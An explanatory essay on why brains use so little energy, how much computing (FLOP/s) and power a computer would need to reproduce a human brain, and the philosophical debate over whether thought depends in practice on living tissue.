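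Sparse coding applies the same idea to a group of neurons by representing each thing with a few active cells. If 20 neurons out of 1,000 are active at a time, they can form more than 10^41 different patterns, so the group can distinguish many things with few spikes. Researchers disagree about which way of doing this uses the least energy. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, a paper on the visual cortex, argues that the high energy demands of communication favour a few neurons firing vigorously over many firing slowly.

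Synapses also seem to transmit less information than they could, to save energy. When a spike arrives, a synapse in the cortex often fails to release any chemical. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes theoretical work that explains this unreliability as a way to transmit more information per unit of energy. It also describes an experiment on the synapses that pass signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Currents larger than the natural size transmitted more information, but both larger and smaller currents transmitted less information per unit of energy.

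### Keeping memory and messages close

Ordinary computers use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on making artificial networks more like neurons, gives an example in which adding two numbers takes about 20 quadrillionths of a joule, while fetching them from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much. Engineers reduce this difference by having the computer use each number many times per fetch, but they can't eliminate it.

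A synapse has much less of this problem because its strength is itself a stored memory. The stronger the synapse, the more an arriving spike affects the next cell. The synapse does this without fetching anything, whereas a computer would have to fetch a number from memory and multiply by it.

Short wiring also saves energy. A spike has to change the voltage along the whole axon, so a longer axon of the same kind needs more energy, as well as more space and upkeep. *Making BREAD*, a paper on borrowing the brain's methods for AI, describes how the brain packs its wiring into three dimensions, with dense connections nearby and few over long distances. Any two neurons are still only a few connections apart. A neuron in these areas receives inputs from about 10,000 of the billions of neurons in the cortex, according to Chiel and colleagues. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the connections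 if each neuron has a fixed number of them, but would quadruple them if every neuron connected to every other.

Neurons can signal over the shortest distances without spikes. Sterling and Laughlin argue in their book that brains do as much as they can with chemistry, which uses little energy, and use electrical signals where chemistry would be too slow. Switching one protein on or off may take a single molecule of ATP, while a spike takes a hundred million or more. But molecules spread by drifting at random, and the time this takes increases with the square of the distance. A small molecule needs about a thousandth of a second to drift a thousandth of a millimetre, and about 17 minutes to drift a whole millimetre. Chemistry therefore works well inside a synapse, but a message carried across the cortex by drifting molecules would take days.

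### Analogue signals and exact arithmetic

Neurons also save energy through analogue computation, which means calculating with physical quantities that vary smoothly. When currents from several synapses flow into the same branch of a neuron, they add up without any machinery for addition. A digital computer represents numbers as strings of zeros and ones and needs a circuit of switches to add them.

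The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar compared analogue and digital computation in *Analog Versus Digital* (1998). In one of his examples, an analogue circuit adds two numbers with a single wire, because currents that meet in a wire add together, while a standard digital circuit needs about 240 transistors to add two eight-bit numbers. But noise disturbs the analogue current, and the circuit cannot distinguish a small error from a slightly different number, so errors build up from one step to the next. A digital circuit has to distinguish only a high voltage from a low one, so it can remove small errors at every step.

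The better method depends on how much precision the job needs. Each extra bit of precision means telling apart twice as many levels of current, so the noise has to be half as large relative to the signal. In a simple analogue circuit that takes about four times the power. A digital circuit just needs more wires and switches, and for addition its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of bits. In rough terms, for b bits,

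analogue cost = A × 4^b
digital cost = D × b

where A and D depend on the circuits. Suppose A is 1 and D is 100. For two bits, analogue costs 16 and digital costs 200. For eight bits, analogue costs about 65,000 and digital costs 800. The numbers are invented, but Sarpeshkar's conclusion has this form, with analogue cheaper at low precision and digital cheaper at high precision.

He also argued that a hybrid could be more efficient than both. It would divide a precise calculation among several imprecise analogue units and clean up their signals regularly, as digital circuits do. Using the invented figures, four two-bit units would require 64 in total. Even if cleaning up and combining their results required another 200, the hybrid would require 264, compared with 800 for the digital circuit.

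Sarpeshkar suggested that the brain works somewhat like this. A neuron adds its inputs as smoothly varying currents, then either fires or doesn't. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, a paper on brain-like chips, likewise treats spikes as effectively digital signals. An axon renews a spike as it travels, so the signal doesn't fade. But the timing of spikes can vary smoothly, so the match with a digital circuit isn't exact. Sarpeshkar's analysis began with electronic circuits, and it doesn't restrict the advantage of analogue or hybrid computation to living cells.

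If this account is right, brains should do well at tasks that combine many rough pieces of evidence into an answer that needn't be exact. In face recognition, for example, thousands of neurons can each be slightly wrong, but their errors tend to cancel out as long as they are mostly independent. Catching a ball also needs only enough precision to get a hand in the right place.

Long multiplication is different because every digit has to be right. Storing a ten-digit number exactly takes 34 bits. With the invented energy figures, a single analogue signal of that precision would use about 3 × 10^20 units of energy, and a digital one would use 3,400. A brain could in principle divide the work among many imprecise components, but it would need to keep the digits separate, store them reliably and carry between them. There was little evolutionary pressure for such a circuit. People are bad at arithmetic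 partly because their neural signals are noisy and partly because their working memory is limited. Pencil and paper help with both problems, because written digits stay separate and don't fade.

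## How much computing would it take to reproduce what a brain does?

Engineers know how much energy a chip uses per operation, but to compare that with the brain's 20 watts, we need an estimate of how many operations a computer would need to match a brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 per cent. He notes that he isn't a neuroscientist, and neuroscientists have no agreed answer.

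### Four ways to estimate

Carlsmith compares four methods and relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's cells and signals in enough detail to do the same tasks. It is hard to know which details the model must include.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, takes about a billion calculations per second. He scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. This estimate is reliable only if the computer does everything the retina does and the rest of the brain works in a similar way. Carlsmith is unsure of both, so he gives this method less weight.

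The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing required. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules (the Landauer limit), so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation the computer needs corresponds to at least one bit erased in the brain, then about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, but he doubts the true requirement is higher.

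The communication method starts from the number of signals that travel along the brain's connections. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated this traffic, multiplied it by the ratio of arithmetic to traffic in a few existing computers, and got roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Nobody knows whether brains have the same ratio, and Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly.

None of these methods finds the minimum number of FLOP/s needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. A low estimate could therefore refute the answers claim (that a computer needs more than a brain to reach the same answers, whatever process it uses), but a high estimate couldn't establish it.

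A computer with enough FLOP/s would also need the right software to work as a mind. Supercomputers passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but that did not by itself produce an artificial mind. In machine learning, creating the software takes much more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that classifies an image with about 10^10 operations but needed about 10^19, a billion times as many, for its training.

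### Counting signals at synapses

For the synapses, the mechanistic estimate is

FLOP/s = S × r × k

where S is the number of synapses, r is the average number of spikes that arrive at each synapse per second, and k is the number of operations needed to calculate the effect of one spike.

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith takes r, the average number of spikes per second in each neuron, to be between 0.1 and 1. Many older estimates used 10 or even 100, but the brain probably couldn't supply the energy for those rates. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Later experiments showed that mammals' spikes use less energy than researchers had assumed, so the real maximum may be higher. An average of 10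 would raise the top of the range of computing estimates tenfold.

The lowest value of k is 1, for a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition needn't be precise, because a synapse seems to have only a small number of distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith's highest value, 100, leaves room for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over several thousandths of a second, for which Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations, and for complications that neuroscientists don't yet understand.

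Multiplying the lowest values for synapses, spikes per second and operations per spike gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Values in between, such as 3 × 10^14, 0.3 and 10, give about 10^15 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's values put c, the number of operations per synapse per second, between 0.1 and 100. The earlier example used 10,000 because it updated every synapse whether or not a spike arrived. With a human number of synapses, that method would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives reduces the work on synapses by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 without leaving out any spikes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also expect large savings from this approach, but caution that the savings shrink in big, densely connected networks with many spikes, because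 tracking so many events takes a lot of computing.

### How complicated is one neuron?

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times per second or more, so this can take as much computing as simulating the synapses.

The simplest models add up a neuron's inputs and apply a threshold. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the membrane, needs about 1,200 operations per neuron per millisecond, or roughly 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

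In their basic form, these models treat a neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres where signals can interact before they reach the cell body. In a study first released in 2019 and published in 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues investigated how much this adds. They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide. But when they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a type of synaptic receptor, from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

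Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition. That comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons, which is two million times his central estimate for the brain.

This is evidence for a high figure, but it probably overstates how much computing reasoning needs. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. They also required their network to match the neuron's voltage and exact spike times, which may not matter to the rest of the brain. A system can also be hard to predict without its complexity doing anything useful. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't perform a supercomputer's calculations.

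There is also an argument that dendrites should add little computation. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and then applies a ten-operation formula to the total, which makes 1,010 operations. With ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own formula, and the cell body combines the ten results and applies the formula once more. The total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of these extra steps can't exceed the number of inputs. But this comparison is with a program that processes every input every time. If the program skips silent synapses but has to recalculate hundreds of branches every millisecond, dendrites could multiply the total by a hundred or more.

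Simulating a neuron's physical structure takes even more computing. Carlsmith estimates that simulating a brain with models like the one Beniaguev and colleagues started from would take around 10^24 FLOP/s, though he calls that figure very loose. The philosopher Paul Thagard, who thinks the chemistry of neurons matters to thought, estimated 10^21 calculations per second by counting proteins as processors. Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, has estimated that simulating the brain at the molecular level in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at most a few millionths, while an ion channel may take thousandths of a second to open. They consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful.

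### What researchers have simulated so far

The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, built one of the most detailed large simulations, a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its researchers had no complete wiring diagram to copy, so they placed connections mainly where the simulated branches of two neurons came close together, then removed enough to match measured densities. In 2024, Lu and colleagues used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI) for a human-scale model with much simpler biology.

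Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed for two kinds of human-brain model. One uses very simple neurons, and the other divides each neuron into five compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. They conclude that either model would need a large cluster, but no more computing than the biggest AI clusters offer, such as xAI's Colossus with its 100,000 H100 chips. Neither model includes the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so the simulated person couldn't form new memories.

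The lack of data is a bigger obstacle than the lack of FLOP/s. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum essay that draws mainly on the same survey, points out that an emulation needs both a scan of the brain and the rules by which its neurons turn inputs into outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that scanning a mouse's brain in enough detail would take twenty of the fastest electron microscopes about four years. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article about the survey, says that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

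### From operations to watts

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts, so at best it does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Dividing the FLOP/s of a brain model by that number gives the watts needed to run the model. The table gives this figure for models at several levels of detail, using rounded totals for 100 billion neurons.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s | Power on H100s | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
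|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated 100 times per second | 10^13 | 7 W | about a third |
| Izhikevich model | 10^15 | 700 W | 35 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 10^17 | 70 kW | 3,500 times |
| Seven-layer network | 10^21 | 700 MW | 35 million times |
| Detailed branching model | 10^24 | 700 GW | 35 billion times |

The chip would use as much power as the brain if reproducing what the brain does took about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. At his central estimate, the computer would use as much power as a small microwave oven. The power in the last row is about 15 times the average used by all the world's data centres in 2024, based on the figure in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

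These estimates understate the power a computer would need, because they cover only the arithmetic, at the chip's top speed. Real programs leave much of a chip idle while it waits for data, and a data centre also needs power for cooling. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts a data centre's total power use at 1.2 to 1.5 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. If the chip did useful arithmetic 30 per cent of the time while drawing full power, and the data centre used 1.3 watts per watt of computing, the 700 watts would become about 3,000.

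Memory makes a larger difference. At one byte per synapse, a human brain's synapses would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A standard H100 can do 10^15 operations per second but has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take 1,250 to 12,500 of them just to hold the synapses. Even if each drew only 100 watts while mostly idle, together they would use 125 kilowatts to 1.25 megawatts. Izhikevich didn't have enough memory to store the synapses in his own brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every time step.

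On today's GPUs, the copying claim looks true even if simple neurons are good enough, because any copy with as many synapses as a human brain would use thousands of times the brain's power. But the memory problem arises because these chips separate storage from arithmetic, and other designs may reduce it. It also adds a factor of only about 200 to 2,000 to the central estimate, whereas switching from the simplest neuron in the table to the most detailed adds a factor of 100 billion. The size of the brain's advantage therefore depends mainly on how much biological detail reasoning needs.

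### How much detail does reasoning need?

Some evidence suggests that brains don't depend on fine detail. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce a rhythm that drives the muscles there. Carlsmith describes simulations of this circuit that produced much the same rhythm with very different synapse strengths and cell properties, so a copy wouldn't need to get every value right. Izhikevich and a colleague found that changing one spike out of millions in their simulated network completely reorganized its firing within half a second. Real brains are full of noise that shifts spikes, yet people go on thinking, which suggests that most thinking doesn't depend on the exact time of every spike. Some circuits do depend on exact timing, such as those barn owls use to locate sounds.

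The limit method also gives a reason to doubt the highest estimates. If the method's premise holds and a brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, then much of the computation in a simulation that needs 10^24 FLOP/s must be unnecessary for thinking.

However, simple models have succeeded mostly in the eye and in circuits that control muscles, where researchers know what the neurons are for. Nobody knows this for most of the cortex, so nobody can say whether a model that predicts 90 per cent of a neuron's behaviour there is good enough. The missing 10 per cent might be noise or might be essential to the neuron's function. More data alone may not settle the question. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulated 6502, from the chip family used in the Commodore 64. They could observe and change anything in the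 simulated chip, but the methods failed to reveal how it organizes its processing.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer models that reproduce only specific behaviours. Researchers lack measurements of what each neuron does, and their models may also leave out necessary biological detail. They have enough computing power, because even if each neuron needed a seven-layer network, simulating the worm would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1 per cent of what an H100 can do.

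Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out how much biological detail a simulation needs by collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies. With a working simulation of such an animal, researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the behaviour is no longer accurate. If the simulation still worked with simple neurons, the estimates near 10^15 FLOP/s would become much more believable, although a fly's behaviour is very different from human reasoning.

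## Does human thought depend on living tissue in practice?

The resources needed to copy a brain depend mainly on how much biological detail thinking requires. Two philosophers have argued from facts about energy that the brain's material matters a great deal. Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy limits undermine the idea that a mind could run on any material. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), argues that evolution had to make the brain depend on its material because any other kind of brain would have wasted too much energy. If she is right, Kelly was roughly correct about wet tissue, though he gave the wrong reason.

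### Why the material might not matter

Both arguments are against functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. A functionalist might define pain as a state that injuries tend to cause and that makes a creature try to get away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, many philosophers have held that physical states with nothing physical in common could all be the same kind of pain. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam compared the mind to a Turing machine, whose description lists its states and the rules for moving between them, but not what its parts are made of.

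John Haugeland, another philosopher, named this feature medium independence in 1985. *Two senses of medium independence* (Williams, 2025) retells Haugeland's example of a chess game played with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. This would still be chess, because the rules depend only on which piece is on which square. In football, a longer pitch changes the game. Haugeland suggested that brain cells and electronic circuits might be two media for the same formal system, a set of symbols and rules like chess. Much of the dispute is about whether thinking is more like chess or football.

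The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini applies the term "medium independent" to physical processes. A corkscrew can have many designs, but every one has to act on a cork, so its job isn't medium independent. Digestion isn't either, because it consists of particular chemical reactions. Digital computation is medium independent because it needs only states that the machine can tell apart. Piccinini thinks neural computation is too, because it depends on the rate and timing of spikes, which an electronic circuit could reproduce.

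Williams points out that Haugeland and Piccinini mean different things. Haugeland starts with a mathematical object and asks what could embody it, while Piccinini starts with a physical system and leaves out some of the details. Chirimuuta thinks people often confuse the two. Neuroscientists can describe a brain area without its chemistry, but this doesn't show that the brain runs a formal system in which chemistry plays no part.

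### Thagard's argument from energy

Thagard's argument has two premises:

1. In the real world, processing information depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material substrate.

He concludes that information processing depends on the material doing it, so substrate independence, also called medium independence, is false in important real cases. He doesn't claim that it is false in every case.

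The first premise is easy to accept, because an animal has to find food and a computer's owner has to pay for electricity, while an imaginary Turing machine needs no energy. Thagard adds that a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind when it passes a threshold. One of his examples is cooking, which gave human ancestors more energy from the same food. He thinks this allowed much bigger brains, which made language and art possible.

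Thagard supports the second premise by saying that neurons burn glucose while chips use electricity, and that neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain, do some jobs with less energy than ordinary processors. The neuromorphic example doesn't help him much because, as Chirimuuta notes, most of these chips use conventional silicon. They save energy mainly because engineers have organized the same material differently, and functionalists have always said that organization matters.

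Thagard's premises also don't guarantee his conclusion. He says that one thing depends on another if changes in the second cause important changes in the first, and he admits that his argument isn't strictly deductive, because this kind of dependence may not carry over from one link to the next. For example, a letter's delivery depends on a van, and the van's fuel use depends on its engine, but a new engine doesn't change the words in the letter. In the forum discussion *Against functionalism*, one contributor makes a similar point about wings. A steel wing has very different energy requirements from a bird's, but both produce lift.

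A machine's material would affect what it can think if the machine needed so much energy that it became too slow or too expensive to run. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that a neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers. That is about the output of a nuclear power station and 25 million times the power a brain uses. No animal could get that much energy, but a large company could buy the electricity, and Thagard says neuromorphic chips would need far less.

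Thagard also criticizes a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers used to defend the idea of uploading a mind. In it, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did, so the person should go on behaving as before. Thagard objects that chips are too big to fit among neurons, work at different speeds and need a different power supply. He compares the idea to mechanical hearts, which surgeons first implanted as permanent replacements in 1982 but which still serve only as temporary ones.

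These are good reasons not to expect such an operation soon. But most of them come from the need to fit chips inside a living head, which isn't a problem for a computer in a building. Thagard himself says that the role of energy doesn't make AI impossible, though its builders will have to duplicate or work around what imagery, emotion and consciousness contribute to human thought.

### Two conditions for practical independence

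Chirimuuta leaves open whether the brain computes at all. She asks whether people could feasibly get everything a brain does out of a different material. In her terms, what a system does is practically medium independent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The system has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have found in the system.

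A system that fails either condition is practically medium dependent. Living cells, non-living organic chemistry and inorganic chemistry count as fundamentally different from each other. "Feasible" means allowed by the laws of nature and achievable within a reasonable estimate of human resources, without unrealistic new technologies. For the brain, Chirimuuta counts only cognitive capacities, so a machine wouldn't have to maintain cell membranes.

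It is hard for one description to meet both conditions, because a more detailed description covers more capacities but takes more resources to run. According to Chirimuuta, the artificial neural networks that scientists use as models of brain areas meet the first condition but not the second. They leave out the chemical processes that govern learning, and they learn at very different rates from animals. A model that included every relevant molecule might meet the second condition, but nobody could run it at the size of a brain. The important question is whether any description in between would meet both.

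Ordinary computers meet both conditions. Engineers could probably build machines from another class of chemicals that did the same jobs, though less efficiently. Practical dependence on a medium isn't limited to living things. Quantum computers should also have it, since no classical computer could match their speed. Similarly, nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

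### Could evolution afford to waste anything?

Chirimuuta supports her view of the brain with what she calls the resource argument, and she introduces it by imagining a forearm as a signalling device. If the arm can only be up or down, it conveys one bit. But an arm can also point at any angle in between. If an observer can reliably tell n angles apart, one arm conveys

bits = log₂ n

so 16 angles give 4 bits, for which a two-position code would need four arms. The drawback is that a small error now changes the message. Sarpeshkar's comparison of analogue and digital circuits is the engineering version of this trade-off.

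The code with many angles is also harder to transfer to another object. A lamp can easily imitate an arm that is either up or down, but not one that uses every angle. *The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024) makes the same point with a flock of sheep. A farmer could send messages by building electric fences that keep the sheep on fixed paths. Goats would work just as well, but the farmer would have to pay for the fences. Alternatively, the farmer and the receiver could slowly work out a code based on how these particular sheep wander on this hillside. That would be cheaper and could convey more, but the code would not work with goats.

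Chirimuuta applies this to the brain. Brains need a lot of energy and material, she argues, so evolution favoured those that processed the most information with the least of both. The most efficient way to do that is to use as many of the physical properties of cells as possible. If a simple description that left out most of those properties could account for everything the brain does, the omitted properties would play no part in processing information, and the brain would be wasting most of its capacity. She concludes that no such description exists, because evolution would have selected against that much waste. She doesn't claim that the brain is perfectly efficient, only that a practically medium independent brain would have been far less efficient.

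She draws on the computer scientist Michael Conrad, who argued in a 1989 comparison of brains and computers that a programmable computer has to work in a way that doesn't depend on most of its own physics. If a program's behaviour depended on the peculiarities of the chip, programmers would have to alter the hardware each time they changed the program. Keeping those peculiarities from interfering also takes resources, such as the fans that stop a computer from overheating. Nobody has to program a brain from outside, so there was no such reason for its function to evolve to be separate from its material.

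She concludes that human-like AGI is not feasible on digital hardware. She thinks the only feasible route is through synthetic biology and artificial life, which are currently far from achieving it. She accepts that artificial networks may already have, or may develop, an "alien" form of information processing that we might want to call intelligence.

### Chemistry that does two jobs

If the resource argument is right, the brain should use its chemistry for thinking as well as for staying alive, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that many kinds of brain activity besides spikes play crucial roles. One of her examples is ATP, which is a signal as well as a source of energy. Astrocytes, cells that support neurons, use it to pass on waves of calcium that change how neurons fire. Outside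 cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less active and seems to be a main reason the need for sleep grows during the day.

In 2016 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called the line between the brain's information processing and its metabolism "porous". The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru go further. According to Research in Estonia (2026), they think the brain's limited energy affects what it can represent and how it learns, and that its levels of organization are tightly coupled because that arrangement saves energy. The Debrief reports that their paper is purely theoretical. They don't claim that consciousness requires carbon-based biology.

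*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, considers what would follow if neurotransmitters, the chemicals that cross synapses, carried part of the brain's computation. Some mental operations might not be computations, the brain might not perform the kind of computation that existing mathematical theories describe, or some neural computations might depend on their physical medium. According to the abstract, nobody has shown that neurotransmitters cannot have this role.

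This work shows that chemistry affects thinking, but a simulation may not need to track every molecule. Adenosine builds up over hours, so a simulation could perhaps represent it with one number for each neuron that makes the neuron less ready to fire. Updating 100 billion such numbers ten times a second, with ten operations per update, would take 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1 per cent of Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain. Simulating fast chemistry inside each synapse would take far more computing power. Tracking 100 chemical quantities in each of 10^15 synapses, a thousand times a second, would take 10^21 FLOP/s at ten operations per update. The computing power needed therefore depends on which chemical processes matter to reasoning and how closely a model has to follow them.

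### Replies from Drayson and Piccinini

The philosopher Zoe Drayson defended medium independence in 2025. According to Chirimuuta, Drayson accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information. But she argues that a computation is a formal system, which doesn't depend on any particular material, so computation in neurons is as medium independent as in a chip.

Piccinini and his co-author Neal Anderson replied similarly to Chirimuuta's 2024 commentary on their book. They say that every implementation of a computation depends on its medium, which determines how fast it runs and how much heat it gives off, but that the same computation can run in another medium with a different speed and heat output. They also reject the idea that a property is wasted if it carries no information, because it may support the parts that do. A computer's casing doesn't compute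 anything, and much of what happens in a brain may likewise keep the cells alive without being part of the thinking.

Giulio Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, answers Godfrey-Smith with a broader definition of computation. He says that a system A computes a system B if simplified versions of the two behave identically, which he writes as

C(A) ≅ C(B)

where C stands for a simplification that ignores fine detail. Under this definition a brain and a computer could share a computation even if metabolism and information processing overlap in the brain.

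These replies don't answer the practical question, though they seem right about computation in general. Something can be medium independent in Drayson's sense and still be impossible to run on any computer people could build. Chirimuuta says that knowing the brain runs a formal system would be useless if a second copy required a data centre the size of Asia. Ruffini's definition also leaves open how much detail the simplification can ignore before the copy stops reasoning like a person. Anderson and Piccinini agree with Chirimuuta that a sparse description won't capture everything relevant in the brain, and say that reproducing neural computation, rather than simulating it, requires neuromorphic chips. But they also point out that prototype neuromorphic systems already recognize images much more efficiently than ordinary digital processors do, which suggests that at least some of the brain's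 methods work in other materials.

### Does using a material mean depending on it?

Even if the brain uses the properties of its material, the resource argument is wrong to conclude from this that those properties are essential to what the brain does. Sarpeshkar's analogue adder, for example, is efficient only because of the way currents add in a wire, but a digital circuit can produce the same sum. Some of the brain's chemistry may be like this. The shape of a receptor protein matters a lot to the synapse, but perhaps the rest of the brain is affected only by how much the receiving cell's voltage changes and for how long.

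Unused capacity also isn't always wasteful, because using it takes energy. The synapses that pass signals from the eye to the thalamus seem to leave some capacity idle for this reason. The brain sends messages over long distances as spikes, which take a lot of energy and are fairly uniform. The arm example has a similar limit. Sailors signalling with flags used just eight positions for each arm, 45 degrees apart, because finer differences would have been hard to read across the sea.

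Chirimuuta accepts that the brain has to control noise, and that this limits how many properties it can use. But the limit may be a more serious problem for her argument than she acknowledges. A brain has to keep working through fevers, hunger and minor injuries, while its cells constantly replace their proteins. Two people's brains also differ in many small ways, yet both people can learn that seven eights are 56. These facts suggest that evolution did favour brains whose reasoning doesn't depend on every detail of their material. The simulated crab circuits described earlier also support this, because they produced much the same rhythm with very different cell properties.

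None of this makes the brain medium independent in practice, because a brain could tolerate changes in many details and still depend on thousands of others. But it does mean we can't tell from the need for efficiency alone how many details a copy could leave out. Neuroscientists still disagree about this, as Chirimuuta says. She cites a highly simplified model of part of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

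### Which capacities does a copy need?

Her second condition requires a description that covers every known cognitive capacity. That strictness makes sense in a test of whether two systems are equivalent. Without it, a pocket calculator could count as another implementation of a human brain because both can multiply. But a machine could fail the test without being any worse at reasoning. Suppose a digital copy of a mathematician proved the same theorems by the same steps, but coffee and lack of sleep didn't affect it the way they affect a person. It would lack some of the brain's known cognitive behaviour, but few people would say that it couldn't reason like a mathematician.

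The condition is even harder to meet if, as Chirimuuta also argues, no clear line separates the brain's cognitive properties from its other properties. It is then unclear which capacities a copy may leave out. If it may leave out hardly any, it is unsurprising that only living brain tissue meets the condition, and we learn little about reasoning in particular. She does suggest treating practical dependence as a matter of degree, so we could ask how strongly each capacity depends on the material. Smell might depend on it much more than mental arithmetic does.

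Her definition of human-like AGI raises a similar problem. She defines it as an AI system that achieves the whole suite of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's algorithms in a digital machine. *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, an abstract for a conference talk (Chirimuuta, 2026), describes a separate debate about whether consciousness is a kind of computation or a property that only living organisms can have. If only living things can be conscious, human-like AGI in her sense is impossible on a digital computer, even if the computer can copy every step of human reasoning. So her conclusion could be true for reasons unrelated to the resources that reasoning requires.

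### Can silicon use its own quirks?

The advice to use whatever properties a material has applies to silicon as well as to cells. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed something similar in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm. The knowledge in an ordinary AI model is a set of numbers that can be used on any suitable chip. Hinton calls this knowledge immortal because it survives when a machine breaks. But for this to work, every chip has to follow instructions exactly, which takes energy and expensive manufacturing.

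Hinton suggested giving up this kind of immortality. In what he calls mortal computation, a network learns to work with the quirks of one particular device, including some that its makers never measured. For example, voltages could represent the activity of artificial neurons, and conductances, which measure how easily current flows, could represent the strengths of the connections. The total current flowing into the next neuron would then be

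I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

where V is the voltage and G the conductance at each connection. The device multiplies and adds without any digital circuits for doing so. Hinton thought that mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts.

The disadvantage is that nobody can simply copy what the network has learned. Connection strengths that suit one device would be slightly wrong for another, so a new device has to learn by imitating the old one's answers. Suppose that training a digital model takes 1,000 units of energy and the model will run on 10,000 machines. Copying takes almost no energy, so each machine's share of the training is 0.1 units. If teaching one mortal machine took 10 units, teaching 10,000 would take 100,000. The mortal machines would use less energy in total only if each saved more than 9.9 units while running.

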